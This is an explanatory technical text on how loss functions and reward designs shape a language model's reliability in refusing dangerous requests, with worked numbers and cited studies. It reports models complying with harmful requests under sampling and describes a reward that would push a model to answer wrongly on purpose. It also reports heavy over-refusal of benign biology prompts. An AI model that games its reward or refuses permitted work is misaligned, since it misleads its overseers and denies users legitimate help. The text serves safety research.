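Suppose a model refuses a certain kind of dangerous request with probability 0.999. Over 10,000 such requests, it fails about ten times. At 0.9999 it fails about once, but the improvement lowers the average cross-entropy by only

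−ln 0.999 + ln 0.9999 ≈ 0.0009.

Raising the probability of a refusal from 0.999 to 0.9999 lowers the cross-entropy loss by about 0.0009. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the loss by 0.59, about 650 times as much. Even the choice of wording affects the loss more than the first change does. If half of the example refusals begin with "Sorry" and half with "I", the model can't predict which word comes first, and that uncertainty adds an average of 0.69 to the loss per example.

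Under cross-entropy loss, the size of the gradient on the refusal logit equals the model's remaining probability of failing to refuse, so it shrinks as the model improves. If refusal depended on a single logit that could move freely, with a step size of 0.1, raising the probability of refusing from 0.5 to 0.999 would take about 10,000 steps, and reaching 0.9999 would take about another 90,000.

Once a model refuses a dangerous request with probability 0.999, focal loss gives it almost no further push toward refusing. With γ = 2, the loss at that point is about one billionth, and the push is over 300,000 times weaker than under cross-entropy. Focal loss would also magnify the effect of mistakes in the training examples. If one example reply in 1,000 complies with the dangerous request, cross-entropy is lowest at a refusal probability of 0.999, while focal loss is lowest at 0.927. A chatbot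 that reached the focal loss minimum and sampled its replies from the resulting probabilities would comply about 7% of the time.

### When sampling exposes a small probability

Label smoothing caps the probability of the intended token at about 1 − α. With α = 0.1, the cap is about 0.9, even when the case for refusing is clear. This does no harm if the chatbot always picks the most likely token, but if it samples from the full distribution, about one token in ten will be random.

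Most of those random tokens are nonsense rather than the start of a harmful answer. With a vocabulary of 128,000, each unintended token has a probability of about 0.0000008. If 100 of them could start a compliant reply, their combined probability is 0.00008. That is still almost as large as the 0.0001 failure rate of a model that refuses with probability 0.9999.

Many chatbots cut off unlikely tokens before sampling, a step that *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) interprets as undoing smoothing. In this example, keeping the most likely tokens until their probabilities total 0.95 would leave about a 5% chance of a random token, while dropping every token with a probability below 0.001 would remove that chance.

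Sampling also exposes failures in models trained without smoothing. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four small models on 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. At temperature 0 a model picks the most likely token, and at temperature 1 it samples from its unaltered probabilities. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the grader's verdict changed between seeds on 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. A change could be between refusal and partial compliance, and full compliance was least common at temperature 1. Hardware rounding and inconsistent grading probably explain the changes at temperature 0.

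Sampling more replies reveals rarer failures. In the test by Angell and colleagues described earlier, Phi-4 gave a harmful reply to 1.0% of the 313 requests and OLMo 3 to 0.3% when the models always chose the most likely token. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful reply to 27.1% of the requests and OLMo 3 to 17.9%.

### Preference losses reward a gap

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred to the other. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has the loss

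−log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)),

where σ is the sigmoid function and β is a constant, here 0.1. Δ⁺ is the change in the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to a reference model, usually the model before this stage. Δ⁻ is the same for the other answer.

Unlike cross-entropy, this loss can keep pushing down the probability of a harmful reply that is already unlikely. When the dispreferred answer is a harmful reply, cutting its probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 widens the gap by 2.3, as much as cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01. If the gap starts at zero, either cut lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.585. But the loss penalises only the harmful reply in the pair, and a model can fail in many other ways.

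The gap can also widen while both answers become less likely. Suppose the probability of the preferred refusal falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and that of the dispreferred answer from 0.2 to 0.01. The gap again widens by 2.3 and the loss falls as much as before, but the model is now half as likely to give the refusal. The probability of all other replies has risen from 0.2 to 0.69, and the loss doesn't determine what those replies are.

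In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. In their simplest experiments, they trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" became more likely. They think this happens because similar answers have similar internal representations, so making one less likely also makes the other less likely. The remaining part of the training update can favour words with the opposite meaning.

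In the main experiment, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct were trained purely to refuse unsafe prompts. Each training example paired two replies sampled from the model, with refusals preferred to non-refusals and a separate reward model breaking ties. Both replies were refusals for over 70% of the prompts, so training often penalised one refusal in favour of another. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-back prompts fell similarly. Since the training did not aim to preserve helpfulness, a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the fall.

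Razin and colleagues propose filtering out the pairs most likely to cause displacement. They add up the model's internal states over the tokens of each answer, giving h⁺ for the preferred answer and h⁻ for the other, and compute

h⁺ · h⁻ − |h⁺|².

A high score means the two answers in a pair are too similar. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates. Adding a cross-entropy term on the preferred answer also kept refusal rates from falling, but raised them less. Keeping more than 15% of the pairs made refusal rates fall again.

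Later work supports the diagnosis more than the filter. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) tested the filter on general preference data and found that it did worse than plain DPO. Plain DPO scored 9.4 and 16.8 on two performance measures, compared with 6.2 and 11.9 when the filter selected half of the pairs. The test didn't measure refusals, so the filter may still suit safety data full of near-identical pairs.

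Changing the loss is an alternative to discarding data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) examined preferred summaries whose probability had fallen in the first pass through the data. In the second pass, the probability kept falling for 99.99% of them under DPO and 10.91% under the paper's modified loss. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that a cross-entropy term largely suppressed the fall in probability in its experiments, but it didn't test training without the term.

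DPO has another weakness even when the pairs are distinct. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that its push towards the refusal fades as the gap widens. The push is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(β × gap)), which, with β = 0.1, falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.007 at a gap of 50. A gap that size is plausible because log-probabilities add up over all the tokens of an answer. The model can reach it by making one harmful answer extremely unlikely, without becoming much more likely to refuse.

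### Reinforcement learning rarely meets a rare failure

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader (often another model) gives each one a reward, and training raises the average reward. A failure with probability ε and penalty C lowers that average by only εC. With a penalty of 1, for example, a failure rate of 0.0001 lowers the average by 0.0001.

A larger penalty helps in principle. If the penalty is C and the model fails to refuse with probability ε, the average push on the refusal logit is Cε(1 − ε), which is C times the cross-entropy push. With C = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, it is about 1, but all of it comes from the one reply in 1,000 that fails. If the developer samples eight replies per request, 99.2% of the groups contain no failure. When every refusal in such a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group under methods that compare each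 reply with the group's average.

Some methods also remove the effect of the penalty's size. The standard form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, so one failure among eight replies has the same influence whether the penalty C is 1 or 1,000.

A form of displacement can also occur with GRPO. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that the probability of correct answers often fell or barely rose during training. According to *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), the effect is worse when the wrong answers resemble the correct ones or were already unlikely. If a model nearly always refuses, its failures to refuse would also be unlikely, though neither paper studied refusals.

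One remedy is to seek out failures. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) train a second model to write low-reward replies, then lower the probability of those replies in the main model. Their toy experiment used two-token replies, so they could compute the total probability of offensive output exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly and then stalled, while their method kept reducing it. Average reward was almost the same for both methods.

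The method gave a better trade-off between average reward and the rate of very bad replies in models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. It needs roughly twice the computation per update, and it may work less well when the main model fails so rarely that the second model has little to learn from. It also leaves the developer with a model trained to misbehave, which someone could steal or leak.

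### Penalties that depend on severity

OpenAI changed what its graders reward. Its earlier safety training taught models either to comply or to refuse, depending on the apparent intent of the request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the replacement, which the company used for GPT-5. Supervised fine-tuning teaches three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning the reward is

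r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has s = 0, and a borderline one falls in between. A refusal can earn a high h if it offers useful alternatives.

The table shows how human reviewers judged replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The first pair of models differed only in safety training. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. The remaining helpfulness judgements were ties.

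| Measure | Controlled pair: refusal training | Controlled pair: safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful reply | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

In the controlled pair, safe completion also cut the share of replies rated clearly unsafe by a third. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, it matched refusal training on safety and scored about half a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies to these prompts, 14.7% involved moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models in the controlled pair differed in both stages of training, so comparing them can't show how much of the gain came from the reward.

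The reward depends on severity, but it can't make a catastrophe count a thousand times as much as an unhelpful reply, because both earn zero at worst. Suppose a full answer has h = 1 but has a probability q of being graded a severe violation, while a cautious partial answer reliably earns 0.6. The full answer earns 1 − q on average, which is more than the partial answer earns whenever q is below 0.4. Lowering that threshold to 0.001 would require a reward of about −399 for a severe violation.

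### Rewards for the worst replies

Risk-averse training uses the average reward over the worst fraction of replies, the CVaR measure described earlier, instead of the average over all replies. A failure with probability 0.001 and loss C contributes 0.001C to the ordinary average but 0.1C to the average over the worst 1%. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applied this method to GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older language models, to reduce toxic and negative text.

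The right fraction depends on the use, since strong risk aversion can make a model needlessly unhelpful. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a single model that takes the fraction as an input, so an operator can change it without retraining. It performed about as well as separate models trained for each setting. But the objective doesn't solve the sampling problem, because a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies will usually be missing from the eight sampled for each request.

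In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) train models under a constraint that compares their whole distribution of harm scores with a reference model's. They rank each model's scores and add up the improvements at every rank, optionally giving more weight to the worst scores. Their models were less harmful than ones trained to limit average harm, including on an unfamiliar benchmark, and remained competitive on helpfulness. The constraint ignores ranks where the new model is worse, so a large improvement in ordinary replies could satisfy it even if the worst replies become more harmful, unless the weighting prevents this.

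Risk-averse training also needs a good alternative to the dangerous behaviour. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, an October 2026 study of simulated navigation and locomotion tasks, some control policies met a safety limit on average while a few runs far exceeded it. Those runs could be controlled only when a policy could reliably be both safe and successful. In the navigation tasks, safe runs either achieved little or were too rare. Blanket refusal by a chatbot is similarly safe but achieves little, and the partial answers in OpenAI's training are an attempt to provide a better alternative.

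### Scoring rules as rewards

Another use of the reward is to make a model state its uncertainty accurately. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtract the Brier loss:

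reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the best confidence to state is p, and the average reward is then p². The model therefore does best to choose the answer most likely to be correct and report its confidence honestly.

Cross-entropy would break this incentive, even though it is also a proper loss. A model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being correct, and which honestly reports that confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would score 0. The model would therefore gain by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer is less than about 65% likely to be correct.

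Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The out-of-domain column averages six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The Brier term greatly improved calibration at almost no cost in accuracy, though an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large.

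These experiments did not involve refusals. A developer could similarly reward a model for stating the probability that a request is dangerous. The Brier loss would be a poor choice for rare dangers because it barely penalises understating a small risk. Cross-entropy penalises that error far more, and the objection to it doesn't apply here because the model can't affect whether the request is dangerous. The developer would still need to cap the penalty so that one confident miss doesn't dominate a batch.

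### The price in unnecessary refusals

The simplest way to refuse dangerous requests more reliably is to refuse more requests of every kind. For the service with 100 dangerous requests in a million, raising the probability of refusing them from 0.999 to 0.9999 prevents 0.09 failures on average. If one failure is as bad as 999 unnecessary refusals, a training change that achieves this does net harm when it adds more than about 90 unnecessary refusals, or 0.009% of the harmless requests.

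Higher reliability matters more when attackers keep trying. If the 100 people behind the dangerous requests each tried 1,000 times, about 63 would succeed at least once at the lower reliability and about 10 at the higher one. Counting each of these people once, the improvement would justify refusing up to about 5% of harmless requests.

Some recent models refuse far more than that on harmless requests that look dangerous. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time on 12 benign biology prompts, with five attempts at each. Over the full set of biology prompts, including riskier ones, it refused 97.2% of the time, while DeepSeek R1 never refused. Changing the framing raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from under 1% to 86.7%. With so few benign prompts, the exact figures matter less than the general pattern that a model can refuse often and still have little ability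 to tell benign requests from risky ones.

Some providers run separate classifiers that block requests, so not all refusals come from the model's own training. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models in August 2026 and counted these blocks separately from the models' own refusals. Changing the loss used for refusal training would not affect the blocks. The models' own refusals often depended on the kind of answer requested. When Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions, as requests for explanations of the same topic, the models no longer refused 263 of them.

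An operator can adjust refusals without retraining if the model outputs its decision to refuse or answer as a separate token. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) trains a model with cross-entropy to begin every reply with a special token that marks it as a refusal or an answer. The operator can compare the refusal token's probability with a threshold, or use separate tokens for different kinds of refusal. The model may still occasionally write an answer after the refusal token. The token's probability also depends on the share of refusals in the training data, so the operator has to correct for that share before applying a threshold of 0.001.
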